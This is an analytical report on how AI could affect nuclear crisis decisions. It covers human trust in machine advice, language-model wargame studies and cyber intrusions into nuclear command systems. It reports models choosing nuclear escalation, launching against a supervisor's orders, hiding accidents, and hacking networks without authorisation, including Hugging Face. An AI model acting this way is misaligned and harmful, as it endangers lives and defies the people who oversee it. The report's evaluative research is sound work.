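Military history has examples of too much trust in machines and of too little. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, after failures in the software that tracks aircraft and distinguishes friend from enemy. Crews had habitually relied on the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

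In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn measured these tendencies by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft with some features hidden and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

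Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the likelihood of a change was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

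Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

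The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures look too high, because the advice was right in only about half the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct suggestions. The researchers may have counted people who already agreed with the advice, and so had nothing to change, as rejecting it. The total of 516 cadet trials is about what one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the cadet already agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues warn that people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

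The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often is more secure, and it suggests that training can help. The cadets had studied AI and scored much higher on questions about it, though the experiment cannot show that this caused the difference. They were also volunteers in their early twenties who could check the AI's advice against a picture. A president reading an assessment of an enemy's intentions has nothing comparable. And because the experimental AI was wrong about half the time, the study is weak evidence of how people treat a system that is almost always right.

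"Black Box Warfare", whose abstract is reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes a larger study with a more realistic tool, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of an AI system for choosing military targets. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust, and this was especially so when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

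Senior American officers also trust some uses of AI more than others. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied the system's purpose, precision, level of human control, casualties and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. It fell to 0.47 when the system put the most civilians at risk.

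Trust was also relatively high, at 0.68, when the purpose was collecting intelligence. That is understandable, since collecting intelligence kills nobody directly, but Shanahan fears that this is how errors will reach nuclear decisions unnoticed. The survey measured officers' stated trust in hypothetical systems, not whether they would have caught a mistake.

### Too much information, too many deaths to imagine

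Accurate information can also overwhelm the person who receives it. Slovic and Lin open *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* with an example of psychic numbing, the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi's remark that he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead.

Slovic and Lin's second mechanism is the prominence effect. Slovic (2023) defines it as simplifying a hard choice by picking the option that does best on one prominent attribute and largely ignoring the rest, including things the person claims to value. A president might focus on saving the land-based missiles or winning the war, and pay little attention to the civilians who would die. More data could strengthen this tendency, because someone who cannot weigh thirty facts in eight minutes needs a shortcut. Quist's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on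 Nuclear War Decisions* summarises Slovic and Lin's further argument that social media has made a mistaken nuclear order more likely.

AI could help by reducing the thirty facts to five, but then it matters a great deal which five facts and which options the president sees. Scientific American compares the problem to buying popcorn at a cinema, where a $7.50 medium exists mainly to make an $8 large look like a bargain. A huge strike on a president's list could similarly make a smaller one look restrained, as it apparently did in Slovic and Lin's survey about Iran. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but that most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. Software that drafted only strike options could therefore push a president towards war.

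*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) recommends decision-support systems that account for these limits of human thinking. The European Leadership Network (2026), a security think tank, warns that such systems can also introduce their own biases. Some participants in the 2025 workshop hoped that AI would offset human bias with more balanced analysis, while others feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and so use up the time it was supposed to save.

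### Eight minutes as president

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, to study how people behave under this kind of pressure. The player, as president, learns that missiles are on their way and must decide whether to launch the American land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kütt works, describes retaliatory options that would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

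According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations, then interviewed participants. Weiner told Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when told that the warning was uncertain or might be false. Weiner said that people under pressure fell back on familiar language and habits, and tried harder to protect the missiles than human lives.

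Other researchers can check this interpretation against the transcripts, which became public through a data archive in December 2025 (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*). The participants were not presidents, nobody would die if they chose badly, and the study did not compare AI advice with human advice. Still, telling participants about uncertainty did not stop most of them from launching, so a label such as "AI-generated, moderate confidence" might not stop decision-makers either.

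### Would leaders simply ignore the machine?

One counterargument is that leaders distrust machines and follow their own judgement. Some participants in the 2025 workshop expected national leaders to be wary of AI because most are older, but others said that leaders often accept AI more readily than their subordinates do. The Israeli study partly supports the first group, since it found that military personnel became more sceptical when more lives were at stake.

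But people can distrust advice for coming from a machine only if they know that it did. The participants in the aircraft experiments knew when their adviser was an algorithm, while a president might not know that a general's briefing relied on one.

Officers can approve the use of AI even if they do not trust it, Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. An organisation can also require its staff to rely on a machine. Early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to generate targets, described operators approving strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators' own scepticism would have made little difference.

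Ignoring the software can also be a mistake. If it correctly reported that the twelve trucks were on an exercise, a president who dismissed the report would be in more danger. The passengers on the Iranian airliner were endangered in the same way when the *Vincennes* crew overrode their system. The virtual-reality results give little reason to think that unaided judgement is reliable in those minutes. The reply is strongest against the fear that a president will obediently follow a screen's recommendation.

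### An experiment that would test this

The aircraft studies tested AI advice in a simple task, and *The Nuclear Biscuit* tested a nuclear decision without varying AI advice. A better experiment would have whole teams make a nuclear decision and vary the AI advice they receive, since each hand-off can introduce or remove mistakes. Serving officers and former officials could play the analyst, the planner, the general and the president, working from the same set of raw reports.

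Researchers would randomly assign each team one of four kinds of briefing: written by human staff, written by AI and labelled as such, written by AI without a label, or written by AI with both a label and links to the original reports. Some briefings would contain an early error that made a harmless event look threatening, others would contain an error that hid a real threat, and the rest would contain no error. Apart from their source and labels, the briefings should match in wording and content. Otherwise, a difference in the results might only mean that some briefings were better written.

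Teams would first need weeks of routine work with a system that is nearly always right, so that they have a realistic reason to trust it. Half the teams would then have eight minutes to decide, and half would have two days. The researchers would record whether anyone found the error, how long it took, how confident each person was and what the president ordered. They should also vary whether the list of options includes waiting.

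The main difficulty is finding enough participants. If 40 percent of teams caught the error with one kind of briefing and 20 percent with another, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Few governments could spare that many senior officers, though mid-ranking staff could fill most of the roles.

If teams caught fewer errors when the AI's role was hidden, even with two days to look, that would be strong evidence for Shanahan's argument. If links to the original reports helped teams that had two days but not teams that had eight minutes, a right to check the AI's work would protect a president in a slow crisis but do almost nothing after a missile warning. If teams with eight minutes missed as many errors in briefings written by people as in the AI ones, lack of time would be a bigger problem than the software.

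## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and recommend actions. If an officer asks one for a list of options, its answer may depend on whether it tends to favour force or restraint. Researchers cannot test this in a real nuclear crisis, so they put models in charge of countries in simulated crises and record the models' choices.

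### How a simulation works

A researcher gives a language model a role, a description of the crisis and a list of actions. The model picks from the list, a program works out the consequences, and the next turn begins.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. The same model ran all eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A second model summarised the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no conflict. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences, and did not mention that it was a simulation.

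They scored each action by how far it raised the level of conflict:

| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping things as they are | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear strike | 60 |

On this scale, thirty peaceful gestures offset one nuclear strike. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the researchers also tried two other ways of scoring.

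All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. When the simulation began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21 percent of its actions, which averaged 1.2 strikes per simulation because the eight countries took hundreds of actions between them. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear strike. It chose nuclear strikes about 7 percent of the time.

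Later researchers used newer models, added human players, let the models bluff and repeated the same question to see if the answer changed. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models. In that study, better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### The study behind the 95 percent headlines

In February 2026, news outlets reported that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, six between each pair of models and one with each model playing against itself. The two rival countries in the games loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger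 army.

Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual move, which could be different. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at once. The side with the more escalatory move generally gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear moves, including threats, carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an "accident", in which the program replaced the move with one up to three steps more extreme.

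The paper counts any move at or above a limited strike on a military target as "tactical use". At least one side reached that level in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. But two of the options above that level are only threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. The paper mentions three such threats before any nuclear strike, so nuclear strikes may have occurred in slightly fewer than 20 games. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95 percent as games with nuclear threats.

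The share of moves at the tactical level or above is much smaller than the share of games that include one. The paper lists 28 such moves that were followed by another turn. The final turn of each game could add at most two more, for a maximum of 70 out of about 650 moves, or 11 percent.

| Highest level reached, as a share of games played | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
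| Tactical use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

**Tactical and strategic use.** The models treated small nuclear strikes as a normal way to apply pressure, but rarely went further. All-out attacks happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026) used this result as a mock headline to show how misleading the real headlines could be.

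The three attacks also took place in scenarios that pushed the models towards nuclear use. One briefing said that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The other said that "all options must be considered". The rules also favoured nuclear use, because an all-out attack could win the game immediately and leave the victim no turn in which to retaliate. A real attacker would risk retaliation from the other side's submarines.

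**Deadlines.** Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and justified a nuclear strike by writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

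The deadline may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of them about national survival. Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks the pattern is too consistent for the scenarios to explain. The paper also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. That supports Payne's explanation, but a proper test would run every scenario with and without a deadline.

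The models also never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved a concession or withdrawal, even when they were losing. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, though the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. They also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. If models behaved this way in a real crisis, a technical fault could lead to war.

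### The same question, five times

A long game makes it hard to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of the rules, the opponent and luck. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing eight models on separate multiple-choice questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. Each of those 76 offered five choices: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force or use nuclear force. The researchers put different real countries in the deciding role, shuffled the answers and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

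In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in anywhere from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did.

The answers were often unstable:

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
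|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

On average, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to about one question in four. An officer who asked such a question only once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite answer.

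Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the answers that the researchers examined for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a nuclear strike had less effect than changing the country, at most about 8 percentage points.

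Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always show it on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Nearly every answer from every model opposed acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Would people have done the same?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested human players, so their results cannot show whether models are more aggressive than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, but its game had no nuclear option. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game by simulating whole teams.

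GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use a new AI weapon to pick targets, but all three models were also more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon.

The models were poor at imitating a group of people. Their simulated discussions had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. This may be because the president's first priority was to protect American service members.

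Researchers are trying other ways to include human behaviour in their studies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the choices of eight models in a crisis over Greenland with how countries behaved in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. This setup can show how people respond to a model, but not whether people playing Russia would have made the same moves as ChatGPT.

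The closest evidence on nuclear use is older research, cited by Rivera and colleagues, that did not involve language models. In that research, there was more nuclear use in heavily computerised wargames than in games between people. One suggested reason is that computers do not feel the weight of the decision.

### Can users make the models less aggressive?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that ordinary users can reduce escalation quite easily. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' simulation without a starting conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and ran each version ten times.

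| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The unchanged version produced about six nuclear strikes across its ten simulations, while the version with a request to think about de-escalation produced none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

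The experiment shows that a sentence or two can greatly change a model's behaviour, but not that its advice improved. The researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and a model that always leans towards calm might play down a real threat. A sentence could also make a model less cautious rather than more. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and also chose nuclear use most often.

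Training probably matters more than instructions. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in Rivera and colleagues' simulations, while the version without safety training regularly used them. Payne suspects that training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, though if so, that restraint was not reliable under time pressure.

### Do these games tell us anything about real advice?

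One objection is that the models were only playing a game. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls it a "category error" to treat contests between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study how people think. But it accepts that such contests can help researchers understand the models themselves, which is what matters here.

A simulation's rules can still lead a model to launch nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a board game between two invented countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the other side could not retaliate, and the instructions said that the model's leaders expected it to win. Launching always guaranteed victory. When its side was far ahead and would have won without launching, GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 of its English-language runs. Claude Opus 4.6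 never launched in that situation.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 64 percent of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to the benchmark's crisis questions. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in the rules and instructions. The 95 percent figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. But a military planner might also tell a model to win and give it a deadline, so this sensitivity to rules and instructions is a reason for concern.

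Small changes in wording can matter just as much. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a question or asked it again. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when it was already winning. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised this to 93 percent. When the instruction specified Japanese but the rest of the prompt stayed in English, it launched in 37 percent. Switching languages is not a dependable safeguard, because Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often when the whole prompt was in Japanese but more often when it was in French or Portuguese.

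Critics can also point out that nobody dies in these games. Touchent's instructions never mentioned civilians or morality. Claude Sonnet was already winning in 30 of the English runs. It raised such concerns itself in 13 of them and launched in only 1 of those, but it launched in 11 of the other 17. This difference suggests that researchers should test what happens when the briefing includes realistic estimates of deaths. It does not prove that thinking about victims caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

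The earliest studies can fairly be criticized for using old models, and newer models have been released even since the 2026 studies. Results from GPT-3.5 may not apply to current models. However, the 2025 results that Fujimoto and Benz describe and the wide differences between models tested in 2026 are reasons not to assume that progress has solved the problem.

The most important objection is that no state is known to ask a model whether to launch. Singer doubts that any leader would. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* presents this advisory role as an opportunity, since models could help leaders explore how a crisis might escalate out of control.

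If models do shape those discussions, their readiness to make nuclear threats may matter more than their rare decisions to launch. A model that often suggests threats could add one to a list of options without being asked, and a model that never concedes could leave out ways to back down. A model summarising events could also describe an opponent's accident as deliberate. None of these studies shows that this happens. They measured what models chose when the models were in charge or were asked for a recommendation, and a model might behave quite differently when it only has to summarise reports.

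### What tests of military tools could show

Armed forces could test the AI tools they use to find out how those tools behave in simulated nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model with its own instructions, documents and software may behave differently from the public version.

Testers could give the same crisis reports to the tool and to several teams of experienced staff, and ask each for a summary and a list of options. Reviewers who did not know whether the tool or a team wrote each answer would count how often the lists included a nuclear threat, a concession or the option to wait. They would also check whether the summaries made the opponent sound more hostile than the reports did. The testers should repeat each request many times and change one detail at a time, such as the deadline or the country's name. Using several staff teams is important because experts disagree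 too, and the tool's leanings matter only if they fall outside the normal range of expert answers.

Records from military exercises could then show what officers did with the tool's list of options. If they usually removed nuclear threats it had added, or restored peaceful options it had left out, its leanings would do little harm. If they usually passed the list on unchanged, the danger identified in the simulations would be real, even though no one had asked the model whether to launch.

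## What a cyber intrusion into nuclear command systems could do

An intruder could secretly influence a launch decision by interfering with the networks that carry warnings and orders, whereas people who use an AI adviser usually know about it or could find out. Public evidence gives less support to the familiar fear of a hacker launching a missile than to four less direct effects: blocked communications, false or missing information, leaders who no longer trust their own forces, and spying that the other side mistakes for preparation to attack. In all four cases, a human would still have to order any launch.

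### Blocked communications

A cyber attack could stop a warning from reaching the president or an order from reaching the forces. Cutting the president off completely would be hard, because the American system can send the same order by several routes. Hays lists ground radio, satellites, very low-frequency signals for submerged submarines, and aircraft whose crews can send launch commands to land-based missiles if the ground centres are out of action.

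An intrusion may be more dangerous before communication links fail than after, because a leader who expects to lose contact with the forces within the hour has a reason to order a launch now, or to authorise officers to act alone, as Eisenhower did. Even submarines that would survive a first strike offer little reassurance to a leader who doubts that an order will reach them.

An intrusion could also prevent a launch by blocking the order. The military would count that as a failure of the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, which requires that nuclear weapons always work when their use is authorized and never be used otherwise. But if the order was based on a false warning, the failure would fortunately prevent a mistaken strike.

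### False or missing information

The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, warns that a hacker could make the American or Russian early warning system report an attack that is not happening. A leader might then retaliate before anyone could confirm the report.

The independent sensors that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would also help staff recognize a false warning planted by an intruder. But faults often produce implausible data, such as the June 1980 missile counts that differed from one command post to the next. Staff could not count on such clues if an intruder were trying to mislead them.

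If an intrusion shut down a sensor network during a crisis, officers might suspect that an enemy had disabled it before striking, and a president might feel pressure to act on very little information. The outage could also hide a real attack. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, adds that AI gives an adversary more to interfere with, including the data the AI relies on. Officers might then mistake a deliberate deception for an ordinary AI error.

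### Lost confidence in one's own forces

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), one of its task forces warned that commanders in a major war could quickly lose trust in their information and in their ability to control their forces, and that this trust would be very difficult to regain. Ideally, a system would show its commander whether it had been compromised and whether it was still usable, but the task force found that the technology of the time could not do this.

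An intruder could make leaders doubt their nuclear weapons without damaging anything. If technicians found unfamiliar software on a military computer during a crisis, it might be harmless, but proving that could take weeks. Until then, nobody could assure the president that the weapons connected to that computer would work.

The president might then launch early, while most of the missiles probably still worked, or hold back and rely on the submarines. An enemy that learned of the problem might become bolder, or it might fear a hasty American launch and prepare its own. No public evidence shows which of these reactions is most likely.

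### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Spying on a nuclear command network and sabotaging it may require the same access, so a country that discovers an intrusion often can't tell which the intruder intended. In peacetime, it would probably assume espionage, but during a crisis it could see the intrusion as the first step in disabling its nuclear forces.

Timing makes this worse, because a government may not discover an old intrusion until a crisis. The Defense Science Board recalls that, starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence secretly recorded every keystroke on 16 typewriters in American diplomatic buildings, and that the United States learned of this only from a friendly intelligence service's tip. If a similar tip came during a crisis, the government might mistake years-old access for a new intrusion.

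Kimball, like Saltini and colleagues, worries about intruders who are interested only in the conventional forces that share a network with nuclear forces. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider nuclear retaliation, and Russia published a similar condition in 2020.

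The victim might also blame the wrong country. The task force thought that the United States could identify the source of a massive or sustained attack from the clues it leaves, but that tracing an isolated attack could be slow and difficult. A president who had to decide within half an hour would probably have to guess who was responsible.

The major powers have spied on each other's militaries for decades without starting a nuclear war, and they expect to find intruders in their systems. No publicly known cyber intrusion has led a government to put its nuclear forces on alert. The danger is that an intrusion could coincide with a crisis. Sagan had a similar fear about the false alarms of 1980.

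### Why an unauthorised launch has the least support

Each of these four effects requires only that something stop working or someone be misled. But an unauthorised launch would require a long series of steps to work properly, including some that people carry out with physical objects, so stealing codes would not be enough.

NTI's fact sheet begins with the claim that "nuclear weapons can be hacked" and warns that a successful attack could result in a detonation. It then describes three routes to nuclear use: interference that sets off a chain of reactions, a false warning, and a failure that leaves a country unsure of its control over its weapons. But the first two depend on how people respond, and only the third leaves open the possibility of a launch that no leader ordered. NTI does not explain how such a launch would happen.

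Two counterarguments are stronger. Hays, citing a 2015 study, writes that the complexity of ground command centres, with their many fail-safes and automated signals, could make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely under stress. Kimball fears that misconfigured software, meant mainly for conventional forces, could cause accidental nuclear use. Neither describes how the error would get past the crews who must authenticate the order and turn the keys. Still, complicated systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and outsiders know too little about most nuclear states to rule out such an error everywhere.

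### What the public record shows

The 2013 task force sorted cyber attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two exploit known weaknesses, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. Those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in systems that are otherwise well protected. The task force put only a few countries in the top two tiers, including the United States, China and Russia, and concluded that nobody could confidently defend against them.

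The task force's narrower finding about nuclear forces was that the military regularly checked their reliability and readiness but had not assessed most of the systems from end to end against a top-tier cyber attack. A 2007 Air Force study of part of the land-based missile force was also incomplete. The task force did not find that an attack would succeed.

The report's most alarming passages concern the armed forces in general. Small teams of Pentagon testers, using tools that anyone could download, disrupted military exercises so badly that organisers typically had to restart them without the intrusion. The task force did not say that anyone had done this to a nuclear command post. Its main worry was that nuclear forces might fail when the president needed them, not that a hacker might launch a weapon. It asked Strategic Command to make sure the forces would work.

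More than thirteen years have passed since then, and the board has returned to the subject. Inside Defense reported the board's "deep concerns" about cyber and electronic attacks on the command systems that the president would use in a national emergency. The warnings come from well-informed people, but outsiders cannot judge from the published parts how much the military has repaired.

Audits of weapon security provide only limited evidence about the nuclear command system. NTI cites the Government Accountability Office, the auditor for Congress, which found "mission critical cyber vulnerabilities" in nearly all the weapon systems that the Pentagon was developing. That is good reason not to assume that new equipment is secure. But the finding covers weapons of all kinds, and the public cannot tell from it how any part of the nuclear command system performed.

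The GAO has also examined the National Nuclear Security Administration, the civilian agency that designs and maintains American warheads. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* reports that the agency had fully adopted only four of six basic security practices in its ordinary computer systems, including those it uses to design weapons. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* summarises a later GAO review, which found that the agency was still drawing up a list of the weapons and factory equipment that might be at risk.

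Intruders have also entered the agency's networks. In December 2020 the Department of Energy, which includes the agency, disclosed that a large espionage campaign had reached it, but said the intruders had entered only business networks. Another campaign hit the agency in July 2025, with what the department said were minimal effects. These networks do not carry launch orders, which the military handles. The intrusions show that foreign spies can get into an organisation with nuclear secrets. They could indirectly affect a launch decision if officials came to doubt the warheads or feared that an enemy had learned something important.

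The clearest example of lost contact occurred on 23 October 2010, when launch crews at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 missiles for less than an hour. The missiles made up a ninth of the US land-based force at the time. The Air Force traced the problem to an equipment fault, not hackers. Officials said the president could still have launched the missiles, presumably because of the airborne crews that Hays describes.

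The Warren outage is therefore evidence that a single fault can interrupt contact with a whole squadron, and that a second route is valuable. It doesn't show whether an intruder could do the same. The outage also happened on an ordinary day, when engineers had time to look for the cause. During a confrontation with Russia, officers would have had to consider sabotage immediately, and an accidental fault could have raised as much suspicion as a real attack.

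The DoD Inspector General has only recently begun an audit that addresses NC3 directly. According to its *Project Announcement* (2026), auditors will assess how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks to its high-risk NC3 systems. This audit is much more relevant here than the GAO's work on weapons in general, though the military may keep most of the findings secret.

### What AI changes

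AI makes expert work in computer security much cheaper and faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this by having models attack simulated networks. In April 2026, a model first completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed to compromise it.

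According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network without human help. This implies, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent under the same conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Those conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching or responding. The test network also imitated a company's network rather than a military one. A nuclear command network has staff who look for intruders, and parts of it have no connection to the internet. The test shows that AI can now do difficult work that recently needed skilled people, but it does not measure how likely AI is to get into NC3.

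The result matters more for the 2013 task force's assumption that American nuclear deterrence would remain viable "only because" the most capable attackers were a few states with a great deal to lose, and because the United States was confident it could identify them. If AI gives more states and criminal groups the skills of the middle tiers, there will be more intrusions and more possible culprits. Most intrusions would never reach a nuclear system, but officials would have to find an explanation for each one that came close. AI does less to replace the money, patience and human spies behind a top-tier operation, so the number of groups able to mount one may grow more slowly.

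AI could also cause an intrusion that no government ordered, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. If a model hacked a military network, the victim would probably suspect a rival state first, and might not be convinced by an honest denial.

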